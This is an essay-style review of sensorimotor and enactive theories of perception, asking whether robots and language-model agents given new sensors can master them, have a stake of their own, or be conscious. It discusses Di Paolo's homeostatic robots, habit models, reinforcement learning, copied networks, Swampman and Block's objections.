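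These examples show that an agent can have a skill without a separate model of the results of its actions. But each agent used its skill within one continuing activity, and neither had to predict the result of an untried movement or pursue a new goal. If an agent can do these things reliably, something inside it must differ according to what its untried movements would do. On the ten cells, a tester could recover the agent's expectations by asking it to reach each reading in turn and noting where it goes. Whether to call this internal difference a representation depends partly on how the term is defined.

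A model that predicts the effects of movement is a plausible way for a machine to have the kind of readiness that MacKay found in a person holding a bottle. It would not have to be a model of the scene, which is what O'Regan and Noë objected to. Their theory is harder to reconcile with a claim that Seth attributes to predictive accounts in general, that at any given moment processes in the brain are sufficient for perceptual experience.

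Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, disputes this claim. A downward pull acts on a person walking uphill whether or not they have detected it, and it affects what would happen if they moved differently. Di Paolo infers that the possibilities around an action belong partly to the world and that no inner model can fully determine whether something seems present. He supports this with the difference between the oscillator robot in control and its copy with recorded input.

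The slope shows that the world helps determine what a person can do, but it is less clear that the world helps determine what they perceive before they have sensed its effects. The replay does not settle this either, because an agent with an inner model would also behave differently once its predictions began to fail. The tests can therefore show that an agent knows what its movements would do, but not how much of this knowledge is inside the agent.

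### Prediction and understanding

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, argue that no amount of prediction constitutes understanding. Their letter concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, but the reasoning also applies to sensors. They imagine coloured lights appearing on a wall in a repeating order of green, yellow, red. Anyone who watches for a while can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it.

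They contrast such prediction with instrumental knowledge, which humans and other animals gain by noticing how outcomes depend on their own actions. Passive observation doesn't provide this knowledge, which is why V-JEPA 2 needed recordings of a robot arm as well as video. But a robot that learns by exploring can gain it, because it tries things and observes what difference they make. The tests above require this knowledge.

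Recordings of someone else's actions fall in between. Goddu and colleagues trace the human concept of cause to experience of "our own and others' goal-directed actions", so they have little reason to dismiss such recordings altogether. But the recordings can mislead a network. If an operator always slows the arm before touching something fragile, the network may learn that slow movements go with small forces, and then predict badly when a robot moves slowly against a solid table. A robot that does its own experiments can correct this error by varying its speed regardless of what it is about to touch.

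The letter's second argument is that language models are tools. A map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, because people use them for their own purposes. Language models likewise carry out our tasks and none of their own, and strictly speaking "do not really do anything at all". That remark fits the models of 2024 better than those that now run experiments on robots. But even a robot that passed every test of skill might still be a tool in this sense, because the argument depends on what makes a purpose the agent's own, not on how well the agent predicts or acts.

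### Knowledge in a program

RAX, the language-model agent that learned to use depth and force by writing programs, fits none of these definitions neatly. O'Regan and Noë describe mastery as practical knowledge that can't be put into words, and a program consists of explicit instructions. Someone could write a correct manual on cycling without being able to ride. But unlike a manual, a running program adjusts the robot's movements to the force readings from moment to moment. O'Regan and Noë were also willing to describe a missile's guidance system as tuned to its contingencies, although engineers had designed its rules. Readable rules are therefore a poor reason to deny that a robot has mastery.

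The program and the language model agent that wrote it perform differently on these tests. For example, a program might lower a gripper until the upward force rises by three newtons. If someone reverses the sign of the force signal, the gripper will keep pressing. The program can't find out what went wrong or pursue a goal its author didn't plan for. The agent can do both, because it can look at the failed attempt, try small movements and write a new program, but it is too slow to control the contact itself.

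If the agent includes the language model, the program and the robot, we can reasonably say it has practical knowledge of the sensor. But it is slow to notice changes. A person with new glasses notices the difference at once, whereas the program detects a changed sensor only if its author added a check. While the program runs without the language model monitoring it, the robot is in much the same position as the missile.

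## Whether the agent needs a stake and a past of its own

Goddu, Noë and Thompson called language models tools because the models carry out other people's tasks and none of their own. A robot could pass every test of mastery and still be a tool in this sense. The enactive approach, which has an account of what makes a purpose an agent's own, holds that a signal means something to an agent only if the agent has something to lose. O'Regan's version of the sensorimotor theory has no such requirement.

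### From staying alive to meaning

Varela worked out the argument in his later papers, most fully in one he wrote with the biologist Andreas Weber in 2002. The argument starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas's reflections on metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, a cell has to keep replacing its molecules, using matter and energy from its surroundings, and it falls apart if it can't. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because the cell is free to change its material but also has to.

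Some events help a cell stay alive and others hinder it. Weber and Varela inferred that these events are good or bad for the cell itself, whether or not anyone is watching. If the cell responds to them accordingly, the signals that guide its response have a meaning for it. Thompson's book *Mind in Life* (2007) is about this continuity between life and mind. In *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011), he sums up the idea by describing living as "sense-making in precarious conditions".

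The most doubtful step in the argument is the move from what would end the cell to what is bad for it. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, and a draught can put it out, yet few people would say that the draught is bad for the flame. *Living systems*, which compares the enactive approach with Maturana's, asks why scientists should describe living things in terms of purposes when they avoid such terms for the rest of nature. Maturana, who had developed the idea of autopoiesis with Varela, thought that purposes belonged only to an observer's description. If he was right, the bacterium has no more purpose of its own than O'Regan and Noë's missile.

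However, the cell's standard doesn't depend on an observer in the way the missile's does. A new purpose can turn the missile's errors into successes, but starving kills a cell however anyone describes it. This doesn't by itself show that the cell has a point of view.

### Why self-production was not enough

Chemists have made microscopic bubbles that produce their own membranes and repair them when they rupture. These bubbles are self-producing in a minimal sense, but Thompson points out that they have no metabolism and, unlike bacteria, cannot adjust to their surroundings. It would be strange to say that anything has meaning for them.

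Di Paolo had identified the underlying problem in 2005. A system either produces itself or it does not, so self-production alone sets only one standard, survival, and cannot explain how one situation could be worse than another for a system that survives both. Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity.

Let b be the distance between a system's present state and the limit beyond which it would fall apart. The system survives as long as b > 0. A robust system merely tolerates changes in b. An adaptive system, at least when b is small, distinguishes changes that reduce b from changes that increase it, and acts to slow or reverse those that reduce it.

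Suppose two cells each have reserves for 100 minutes. One drifts until its reserves run out, without responding to their decline. The other starts searching for food when it has 20 minutes left, and stops when its reserves are rising again. Both cells are robust, but only the second is adaptive. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, add that an adaptive cell needs no independent access to the outside world, because it can register how much effort its own regulation takes.

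Barrett objects that the enactive notion of value remains ambiguous even with this addition. The original theory was purely proscriptive, in that it ruled some things out without recommending anything. Barrett finds it unclear whether Weber and Varela went beyond that, and thinks the later work on adaptivity left the question open. The ambiguity affects how much a new sensor could mean to the agent. Only signals of approaching destruction would matter under a proscriptive standard, but signals of modest improvement could also matter under a graded one.

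### A bacterium with a new receptor

Thompson's main example of adaptivity is again the bacterium that swims towards sugar. Such bacteria can detect about fifty chemicals and swim away from some, such as acids and heavy metals.

But the example fits the definition less well than it seems to. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could no longer use a sugar as food still swam towards it. The bacteria were also attracted to some substances that had never been food for them. In these cases, the receptors respond to the chemical itself, not to its effect on the cell's upkeep. The chemicals that attract the bacteria usually do help to sustain them, because natural selection favoured cells for which this was true. Another *E. coli* receptor, called Aer, is much closer to what Di Paolo had in mind, because it responds to changes in the reactions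 that supply the cell's energy.

Biologists have given *E. coli* a new sensor. In 2007 Shana Topp and Justin Gallivan altered the bacterium so that theophylline, a drug related to caffeine, controlled production of a protein it needs to swim straight. The altered cells moved towards higher concentrations of the drug, although it did nothing to keep them alive. Such a cell is alive, adapts in other ways and responds to the new signal, but by the enactive standard the signal has no significance for it, as food or otherwise.

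A new signal therefore matters, even to a living agent, only if what the sensor registers affects how well the agent can keep itself going and the agent uses the signal to regulate what it does. The people who wore the compass belt met these conditions easily, since they already had places to go and reasons not to get lost. The rats with infrared detectors were thirsty and received water when they found the light. In both cases, the new signal became connected to an existing need. An ordinary robot has no such need, so its engineers would have to provide one along with the sensor.

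### The robot with swapped sensors

One way to provide it is to give the robot internal conditions that it must keep within limits. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a system that changes its own settings whenever certain important quantities leave their normal range and stops when they return. The psychologist James Taylor later used this idea to explain how people adapt to distorting goggles. Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, applied it to a simulated robot.

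The robot had light sensors on its left and right and had to approach a series of lights. A new light appeared somewhere in the distance each time the previous one went out. Each neuron in its network had a range of acceptable activity. If r is a neuron's activity and w is the strength of a connection leading into it, then, in simplified form,

Δw = 0 if r_low ≤ r ≤ r_high, and Δw = F otherwise,

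where F stands for a rule that changes the connection. An evolutionary algorithm set these rules. Over many generations, it favoured robots that both approached the lights and kept their neurons within range.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. The robots could no longer approach lights, and in most cases this drove some neurons out of range, so their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, robots began to approach the lights again. Their neurons were then back within range, and the connections stopped changing. The robots also adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors, although they had encountered no such disruption during their evolution.

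This recovery is more impressive than that of the agent on the circular track, which succeeded after a swap because of symmetry. Di Paolo's robot lost its skill and had to regain it. The rules that changed its connections depended only on the activity of its own neurons, and it received no signal that it was moving away from the light. To that extent, the robot corrected itself by an internal standard.

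However, the evolutionary algorithm created the link between keeping neurons within their normal range and approaching lights. Froese and Ziemke point out that this link is largely arbitrary, because a network could return to its normal activity without any suitable change in behaviour. Likewise, if a new sensor's signals pushed the neurons out of range, the network could restore its balance by learning to use the signals, but also by weakening the new connections until the sensor had no effect.

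Iizuka and Di Paolo later gave a simulated agent two separate regions of stable activity instead of one. They wanted to model a preference as something that has no particular location in the agent but both limits the agent's behaviour and is shaped by it. Such an agent has something like a past that affects what it will favour next, which a fixed target for each neuron could not provide.

### Who sets the limits

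Froese and Ziemke regard robots like Di Paolo's as useful models of adaptivity, but not as agents with purposes of their own. The designer or the evolutionary algorithm chose the range for each neuron, and the robot's existence does not depend on its neurons staying within that range. A neuron outside its range does not start to decay, and the robot would still exist if someone deleted the rule for changing connections.

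They illustrate the point with an imaginary robot that Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had described as cognitive. It moves around on a table and must neither stop nor fall off. Froese and Ziemke add the arbitrary requirement that it stay on one half of the table. Crossing the middle would then be a failure only for the experimenter. Even if the edge is less arbitrary than the middle, since a fall might smash the robot, the robot would have done nothing to hold itself together before it fell.

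Adding an input labelled "hunger" would not help either. It may change what a robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think only an observer gives it the meaning of hunger. They consider a more realistic case, EcoBot-II, a robot that gets its electricity from microbes that digest organic matter. Even if it could find all its own fuel, running out would kill the microbes but only stop the robot, which would be the same as before once someone supplied more. Froese and Ziemke do see a hint of something more in the combined system, because the microbes and the robot's search for food would depend on each other.

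Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers should create conditions in which an agent forms and maintains itself, rather than build the agent directly. They call this the hard problem of enactive AI, and argue that sensorimotor theorists need a solution to it too, since exercising a skill requires someone or something that intends to do so. Degenaar and O'Regan would not accept this, because they explain the difference between perceivers and missiles by the range of their capacities. To convince them, Froese and Ziemke would have to show that an agent that doesn't maintain itself in this way must fail at something, not merely that it lacks purposes in their sense.

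### Habits instead of metabolism

Most of what people perceive has little to do with survival. A pianist, for example, hears a wrong note as wrong even though it doesn't threaten her life. Some enactive theorists therefore look for standards that are an agent's own but do not come directly from its metabolism.

Xabier Barandiaran, a philosopher who works with Di Paolo, proposed habits as a source of such standards. *Towards modelling social habits* (Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues, 2019) quotes his definition of a habit as "a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination". The pattern remains stable because acting it out preserves the mechanism that produces it. Someone who always walks home by the river strengthens the tendency to do so, while an unused route fades from memory. A habit is therefore precarious in roughly the way a cell is, since it disappears if nothing renews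 it.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated a robot whose controller works on this principle. The controller records which movements the robot made in which sensorimotor states. When the robot returns to a similar state, the records push it to move as it did before. Each record has a weight w that falls steadily and rises while the robot repeats that part of its behaviour. In simplified form,

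dw/dt = g·n − c,

where c is the rate of decay, g is the rate of strengthening, and n is 1 while the robot is near the recorded state and 0 otherwise. If c is 1 and g is 10, a record survives in the long run only if the robot spends at least a tenth of its time near it. Under certain conditions, patterns formed that maintained themselves across the controller, the robot's body and its environment. Egbert and Barandiaran did not specify in advance which habits should form.

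This gives a new signal another way to matter. Suppose a robot with a compass has developed a habit of patrolling a building by always turning north at the end of a corridor. If the compass starts giving false readings, the robot turns the wrong way, the old pattern gets no more practice, and its records fade. The false readings would then be bad for the habit in the same sense that a lack of sugar is bad for a bacterium. They would not harm the habit if the patrol did not depend on the compass.

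But what is good for a habit need not be good for the agent that has it. Nail-biting and addiction also sustain themselves. To deal with this problem, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran identify the agent, at this level, with a network of activities that support and limit one another (*Sensorimotor Life*, 2017). A habit can then be bad for the agent if it undermines the rest of the network, as drinking may undermine a person's work and friendships. *The Problem of Meaning* treats this kind of sensorimotor autonomy as a serious proposal for designing artificial agents that respond to what is relevant in context.

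Froese and Ziemke's objection still applies in a weaker form, because a programmer chose the rule by which weights rise and fall. But a cell did not choose the laws of chemistry either. The rule in Egbert and Barandiaran's model determines how habits persist but not which habits form, whereas the limits in Di Paolo's robot applied to every neuron from the start and served a task chosen in advance. If persistence can be a standard at all, the habit-forming robot has a better claim than Di Paolo's to a standard of its own. However, a single loop of repeated movement is very little to have at stake, and, as the flame shows, something can sustain itself without having interests.

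### What reward provides

Engineers who want a robot to care about outcomes usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent tries to maximise

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Suppose that a robot receives this reward for reaching its charger, and that its new heat sensor always gives a certain reading three steps earlier. The robot will learn that situations with this reading are worth about 8. A signal that at first had no value for its behaviour has acquired one through experience.

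*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) examines how close this comes to enactive autonomy. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so the paper offers a view from inside the field. It distinguishes a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the origin of the standard it uses. The table is based on the paper's comparison.

| Approach | How the system evaluates its behaviour | Where the standard comes from |
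|---|---|---|
| Learning from labelled examples | It cannot do so without outside labels | The people who made the labels |
| Planning towards explicit goals | It checks whether the goal conditions hold | Conditions set in advance |
| Feedback control | It measures its present distance from a target | A target or cost set in advance |
| Reinforcement learning | It assesses what its actions lead to over time | A reward function set in advance |
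| Intrinsic motivation | It measures, for example, its own learning progress | Less rigidly fixed in advance |

Reinforcement learning does well on the first point, since the agent gathers its own experience and can find out that an action was a mistake long after taking it. It does poorly on the second, because someone else wrote the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton think that curiosity and similar forms of intrinsic motivation come closer, but that no existing method achieves autonomy in the full enactive sense.

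If the designer reverses the sign of every reward, the agent will learn to avoid its charger as competently as it once looked for it. It will be just as successful by its new standard, whereas a cell that reversed all its responses would soon die.

Making the reward depend on the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, would only partly remove this difference. The robot would then learn to keep itself running, which is more than Di Paolo's robot did, but the designer could still remove the battery from the reward function without damaging anything. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance should mean for a machine, but suggest battery charge, hardware condition and learned competence. Rewarding learned competence would bring reward learning close to the work on habits, since the agent would be protecting its own skills.

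### Did evolution set the bacterium's standard?

A defender of reward learning can reply that living things did not choose their standards either. Natural selection gave bacteria their attraction to sugar and people their pleasure in sweetness, which artificial sweeteners can produce with hardly any nourishment. If an external standard disqualifies a robot, it should also disqualify a bacterium. Adler's mutant bacteria make this reply particularly strong, because they swam toward a sugar they could no longer use as food.

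Froese and Ziemke answer, following Thompson, that natural selection can only act on organisms that already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it cannot be the source of their basic standard. An evolutionary algorithm, by contrast, works on agents that a programmer has specified and ranks them by a score the programmer has chosen. Natural selection involves no score, since some organisms leave more descendants than others and those that fail to maintain themselves leave none.

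This answer works for the most basic standard, staying alive, but not for the bacterium's particular preferences, which selection did shape. If those preferences still count as the bacterium's own because its continued existence depends on them, then the origin of a machine's preferences should not count against the machine. Engineers could in principle give a robot a stake directly, as long as the finished robot really had to maintain itself through its own actions. Froese and Ziemke's demand that the designer have no direct influence therefore seems too strong. Their complaint that nothing in present robots depends on meeting the standard is more convincing.

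### A copied network

A stake concerns the agent's present condition. Whether the agent also needs a past of its own is a separate question. This question is practical for machines because engineers can copy what one robot has learned into another.

Suppose a robot spends a month learning to use its heat sensor. Engineers then copy its network into a second robot that has never been switched on. If the two bodies are identical, the second robot will do as well as the first on every test of mastery, without having explored anything.

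In practice, two bodies are rarely identical. The second robot's sensor may point two degrees further to the left, or its joints may be stiffer. A copied skill can then fail badly, like the touch classifier that was nearly useless with other sensors. The second robot would need some experience of its own, but far less than the first robot needed, because it would only have to correct for its own body.

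The copy poses little difficulty for O'Regan, because he treats mastery as a present capacity, however the agent came by it. Exploration would help build that capacity without being part of it, like the scaffold for Degenaar and O'Regan's stone bridge. The copy is harder for Noë to explain, since Froese and Ziemke quote him as holding that a perceiver can learn the relevant patterns only by moving itself. He could reply that this requirement applies only to learning the patterns, and that the copy has knowledge it never had to acquire. Tom Roberts's argument that only acquired knowledge can explain perceptual presence would then need a weaker premise, since a different robot acquired the copy's knowledge.

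The enactive theorist has to ask whether the copy has a stake. Copying will not create one if the first robot had none. But if the first robot did maintain itself, the second will have to do so too, and its surroundings will be good or bad for it from the moment it starts. It has this stake even if engineers can replace it from a backup, just as a bacterium has one even though it usually has many nearly identical sisters, because their survival does nothing to save it.

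There is some tension within the enactive approach over whether an agent needs a past. Varela, Thompson and Rosch defined enaction as a history of structural coupling, but autonomy and adaptivity describe only how a system works now. An enactive theorist must therefore say whether a system with the right organisation but no history would already make sense of its world, or would only be about to start doing so.

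### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a system in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that his words mean nothing, because he never learned them from the things they refer to.

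If Davidson is right, two systems can be physically identical and differ in what their states are about. His argument is most persuasive for memory and names, and less so for perception, since Swampman can walk around a tree and his sensations will change with his movements just as anyone else's would. He would be wrong to think he had seen the tree yesterday, but this is no reason to deny that he sees it today. Similarly, the copied robot might detect a heater in front of it while carrying a map of a laboratory where it has never been.

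Swampman is also a poor model for a copied robot, because the copy's abilities are not an accident like his but come from the first robot's exploration through an ordinary causal process. This matters for theories that derive a standard of success from function, as Hutto does for natural systems. On one common view, an organ's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why the organ is there. Swampman's eyes have no ancestors, so a defender of this view has to accept that they don't have the function of seeing. But the copied network has a kind of ancestor, the first robot's network, which engineers copied because it worked. The defender can therefore still say that the second robot misreads its heat sensor when it makes a mistake.

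Unlike a defender of functions, an enactive theorist can appeal to Swampman's present needs. He breathes, digests and repairs his tissues, so he needs food and warmth as soon as he exists. If the argument from life to meaning works at all, it seems to apply to him at once, even though nothing in his past explains why.

### Animals that perceive at birth

Accidental replicas are imaginary, but newborn animals raise much the same problem. Goats avoid the deep side of a visual cliff within a day of birth. In the 1950s the psychologist Eckhard Hess hatched chicks in the dark and gave them goggles that shifted their view seven degrees to one side. The chicks pecked at a small target from the start, but missed it by the expected amount. They may have learned something about their necks and beaks by moving inside the egg, but they could not have learned where a visible target lies that way.

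A few days of practice made the chicks' pecks more consistent, but they still landed to the side of the target. The chicks had been born with a working link between sight and movement and, in Hess's conditions, could not relearn it. But Held's kittens needed experience to develop normal visual behaviour at all. How much past experience an individual needs therefore depends on what it inherits.

A sensorimotor theorist can count the chick's inherited skill as mastery, since O'Regan and Noë did not require a perceiver to have learned what it knows. But the theorist must decide whether a link that cannot adjust is enough, or whether mastery includes the ability to notice and correct such errors. If it does, Hess's chicks had not fully mastered their own eyes. The enactive theorist must explain how grain can mean something to a chick that has never eaten any. That theorist would probably answer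 that the chick already needs food and that its ancestors' history has fitted its responses to that need. This answer again relies heavily on the past of other individuals.

A new sensor, by definition, has no such inheritance. The agent must get the laws that link the sensor's signals to movement from its own exploration, another robot's, a simulation or an engineer's description. Only a coincidence like the one in the swamp could replace all of these. So a skilled agent with a new sensor will almost always have a history, but this argument does not show that the history must be the agent's own.

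### Building on earlier skills

Even so, an agent's own past may determine what it can learn next. Di Paolo and colleagues discuss this in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, using Piaget's work to answer the old puzzle of how anyone can begin to perceive something new if perceiving it requires mastery of it.

Piaget's answer was that an agent already has schemes, organised patterns of sensing and moving such as grasping or sucking. It first applies an existing scheme to a new thing, which Piaget called assimilation. A baby may suck a toy as if it were a bottle. If the scheme breaks down, the agent has to change it, which he called accommodation. Di Paolo and his co-authors describe the whole process, which Piaget called equilibration, as a dynamical system regaining its stability after a disturbance. The standard of success comes from the scheme, because each step has to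 lead into the next for the activity to continue.

A robot that can lift cups by sight might be given a heat sensor. At first the new signal doesn't affect what the robot does. Then it picks up a very hot cup, the soft pads on its fingers weaken, and the cup slips. If the robot learns to hold a cup by the handle whenever the heat signal is high, the signal becomes part of its scheme for lifting. A robot that only swept floors would have no use for the same signal until heat interfered with its sweeping. The two robots could therefore learn to perceive different things with identical sensors.

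This account connects the agent's stake with its past. A signal matters because it helps an existing activity to continue, and the agent has that activity because of what it did before. The account also gives engineers a reason to add a sensor to a robot that already does many things, since the signal could be useful in each of those activities. But a copy of the robot would inherit its schemes along with its network, and would be ready to learn the same new things. The two would then develop differently if, for example, one encountered a hot cup and the other did not.

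## Judging whether there is experience

A robot could build habits around a heat sensor and pass every test of mastery, yet there might be nothing it is like for the robot to sense heat. Philosophers call the felt side of the mind phenomenal consciousness.

In 2001 O'Regan and Noë thought that sensorimotor contingencies make seeing visual instead of tactile. When a creature or machine uses its mastery of these contingencies in thinking, planning and deciding, they wrote, that "would seem to account for just about all the rest" of what needs explaining about experience. By that standard, a robot that plans a detour because its heat sensor registers a stove is aware of the heat.

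Few people would call a vacuum cleaner conscious because it plans its route around obstacles it has bumped into. Degenaar and O'Regan acknowledge that people do not call a machine conscious just because it can plan or report, at least while its other abilities remain narrow. They compare consciousness with intelligence. A machine with a single ability does not act intelligently, but the flexible use of many abilities may be all there is to intelligence. Consciousness could also consist of the flexible use of many abilities, or it could require something else.

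### What makes a sensation feel present

O'Regan's later work adds conditions to the 2001 account. *How to Make a Robot that Feels* (Arrabales and O'Regan, 2010) lists three puzzling features of sensations: people cannot fully describe them, they resemble and differ from one another in systematic ways, and they feel present. O'Regan argues that people cannot fully describe sensations because they lack access to the details of their own skills, such as the lengths of their muscle fibres. He also argues that sensations resemble one another because their sensorimotor laws do.

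O'Regan explains presence by comparing sensing with thinking. Moving the body changes sensory input, which he calls bodiliness. A sudden change in sensory input also interrupts whatever a person is thinking about, which he calls grabbiness. Thoughts and memories have neither property. O'Regan and Noë had already observed that a person can forget a Latin noun overnight without noticing, whereas a change in the visual field attracts attention at once. A person standing with their back to a precipice knows it is there and could turn to look, but its presence is much less vivid than when they face it.

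O'Regan's book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011) adds two properties, which he summarises in a debate with Ned Block, *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012). Insubordinateness means that sensations partly escape the perceiver's control, and richness means that the world supplies more detail than imagination does. The law S = φ(M, E), which the algorithm for the virtual rat had to explore, helps to separate the properties. Bodiliness requires S to change with the motor commands M, and insubordinateness requires S to change with the environment E as well. Grabbiness is not in the equation because it concerns what the agent does when S changes.

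Engineers can measure some of these properties and build in others. Halting a robot's current computation whenever the force on its gripper jumps by five newtons would give the robot a simple form of grabbiness. A smoke alarm that shuts down a computer would do much the same, so this kind of grabbiness is probably not enough for feeling.

O'Regan thinks these properties explain why an experience feels present, but that the agent also needs two levels of access to be conscious of it. An absent-minded driver who stops at a red light uses the fact that the laws of red currently apply, but he becomes conscious of the red only if he also has access to the fact that he is using them. There must also be a self that has this access. O'Regan believes AI researchers can work on selves and access by ordinary means. He separates these problems from what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem,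 which is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. On his account, a robot with a sufficiently developed self could therefore be phenomenally conscious.

This makes the self very important, and critics doubt O'Regan's conception of it. Thompson thinks bodiliness and grabbiness are not enough. He holds that an experience must appear to the subject as its own, and that only an autonomous system, in the enactive sense, can be such a subject. Degenaar and O'Regan reply that a first-person point of view may depend on sensorimotor know-how rather than biology. They also see no reason why someone must experience their own body to experience a colour. Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian credentials?*, objects that O'Regan leaves out emotion, which a robot may need for a sense of self.

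A robot controlled by a large language model can already refer to itself and keep track of which sensor it is using. If that is enough for a self, engineers may be close to meeting O'Regan's conditions, but they are much further away if a self requires emotion or autonomy.

### Consciousness without thoughts about oneself

Maye and Engel set a lower threshold for consciousness. They based several robot experiments on their model of sensorimotor contingencies, in which a robot weighs the probable results of its actions by how good or bad they are. In *The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* (2016), they conclude that consciousness begins when an agent, prompted from within, uses its knowledge of contingencies to make predictions, and then uses this ability to organise what it does next. In their view, consciousness does not require higher-order thought, meaning thought about one's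 own mental states.

Their earlier robot shows how little this might take. Its knowledge consisted of a small table of probabilities, yet it would apparently meet the conditions if it started comparing its options by itself and chose accordingly. It would not meet them if a sensor reading merely triggered its turn away from a wall.

O'Regan would disagree. *The explanatory status of the sensorimotor approach to phenomenal consciousness* (2014) argues that being conscious of something requires a mechanism similar to the one in higher-order theories. Maye and Engel's conditions may count very simple machines as conscious, though their word "begins" allows for a very limited kind of consciousness. O'Regan's requirement may exclude infants and many animals, though most people think these can feel pain without having thoughts about their own states.

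The experiments can show that a robot makes predictions and acts on them. Whether one concludes from this that the robot is conscious depends on the criterion for consciousness one already accepts, and the experiments cannot show which criterion is right.

### Four cases

The table applies these criteria and Thompson's requirement of a stake to four cases. The naive agent is the network that learned the layout of space by predicting its next reading. The robot is RAX, the language-model agent that used force readings to correct its camera.

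| Criterion | Guided missile | Naive simulated agent | Robot given force sensing | Wearer of the north belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its mastery in thought and planning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signal changes with its own movement | Yes | Yes | Yes | When turning, but not when walking straight |
| Sudden changes seize its attention | No | No | They can stop the gripper, but need not interrupt the reasoning | Yes at first, perhaps less with practice |
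| A self has access to what it is doing | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Makes predictions of its own accord and acts on them | No | It predicts during training, but moves at random | Yes | Yes |
| Has something at stake | No | No | No | Yes |

Whether the missile counts as predicting depends on its design. Some guidance computers estimate where the target will be next and steer accordingly. They do this whenever their program requires it, but it is hard to say exactly what a robot must do differently for its predictions to come from within.

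RAX meets more of the criteria than the missile partly because it includes a language model. The robot that learned to wipe a vase also predicts forces, but it uses a rule from its engineers to turn the predictions into stiffness and does not reason about them. Two robots with similar force sensors can therefore get different verdicts. The verdict on RAX may also change from moment to moment, since its programs can run while the language model is inactive.

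The belt wearer is certainly conscious, so the question here is only whether north itself has come to feel present. The belt's vibrations grab attention because they are touches on the skin. North hardly ever changes direction, so it rarely startles the wearer. One wearer's report suggests that wearers notice the signal less as their new sense of space develops. If so, grabbiness is a poor guide to that sense.

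O'Regan could reply that the wearer would be startled if the whole perceived layout suddenly shifted. Researchers could test this by rotating the belt's signal by 90 degrees while a practised wearer was deep in conversation. If the wearer immediately stopped talking or listening, that would support his account, as long as an equally large but meaningless change in the vibration did not have the same effect.

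### Paralysis, dreams and the colour red

Block's main objection is that the sensorimotor theory treats a cause of experience as part of the experience itself. Moving one's eyes affects what one sees, but so does switching on a lamp, and the lamp is not part of seeing. Jesse Prinz makes a similar case against Noë in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006). If action merely causes experience, a robot could interact with its surroundings in all the ways the theory requires and still have no experience.

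Paralysis seems to support the objection. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a curare drug to find out whether it affected the mind. He remained conscious and could later describe what had happened around him.

O'Regan has a good answer to such cases. The theory requires "not action, but potential action", as O'Regan and Degenaar put it. Someone sitting still at home has the feeling of being there because they know, without thinking about it, that walking one way would lead to the kitchen and another way to the bedroom. A paralysed person can likewise be ready for how things would change if they moved, even if they wrongly believe they can move. For the same reason, a robot would not necessarily stop perceiving when someone switched off its motors.

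Dreams are more difficult to explain. O'Regan and Noë pointed out that the details of dreams are unstable. The writing on a card, for example, may change each time the dreamer looks at it. They took this as a sign that the visual system cannot keep an experienced world stable without access to a real one. This may explain how dreaming differs from seeing, but Block asks what the two have in common.

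He starts with afterimages. If someone stares at a red rectangle and then looks at white paper, they see a green rectangle, which seems to grow as the paper moves away. The apparent width w of something seen at a distance d is roughly

w = θd,

where θ is the angle it covers at the eye, in radians. A real strip 5 centimetres wide covers an angle of 0.1 at 50 centimetres and 0.05 at one metre, so θd stays the same. An afterimage is fixed on the retina, so θ remains 0.1 and the apparent width doubles from 5 to 10 centimetres. The laws of afterimages thus differ from those of real surfaces, although the experiences can be very similar.

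O'Regan accepts the difference and uses it to explain why an afterimage looks coloured but odd. Many of the laws of a coloured surface still apply to it, but others do not. Block then turns to mental images and dreams, which need no stimulation of the eye. He asks readers to imagine a capital D, rotate it a quarter turn anticlockwise and place it on top of a J. Most will see an umbrella, but their image may not specify where the light comes from or how the umbrella would change if they moved. Block repeatedly challenges O'Regan to name one sensorimotor law that seeing, imagining and dreaming of red have in common.

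O'Regan says that in vivid imagery and dreams, the brain is in much the same state as when it is tuned to the laws of red, so it registers those laws as applying when they do not. Block considers this a capitulation, because what seeing red now shares with imagining or dreaming it is a brain state. He asks about a brain in a vat that is, by chance, in exactly the same state as his own. O'Regan agrees that it would experience red, provided that it had the perfect illusion of a real environment and had encoded a past that included seeing red things.

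This concession is larger than O'Regan admits. If a brain without a body can experience red, actual interaction cannot be necessary for the experience. O'Regan can still hold that the brain state counts as an experience of red because of the laws it is tuned to. But this claim is about why an experience has one quality rather than another, and it is compatible with Block's view of where experience occurs.

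The claim about quality has experimental support. Laflaquière describes experiments in which one visual feature consistently changes into another during an eye movement. This artificial contingency can alter how even adults experience the features. However, Block could accept this finding by treating the contingency as a cause of changes in the brain.

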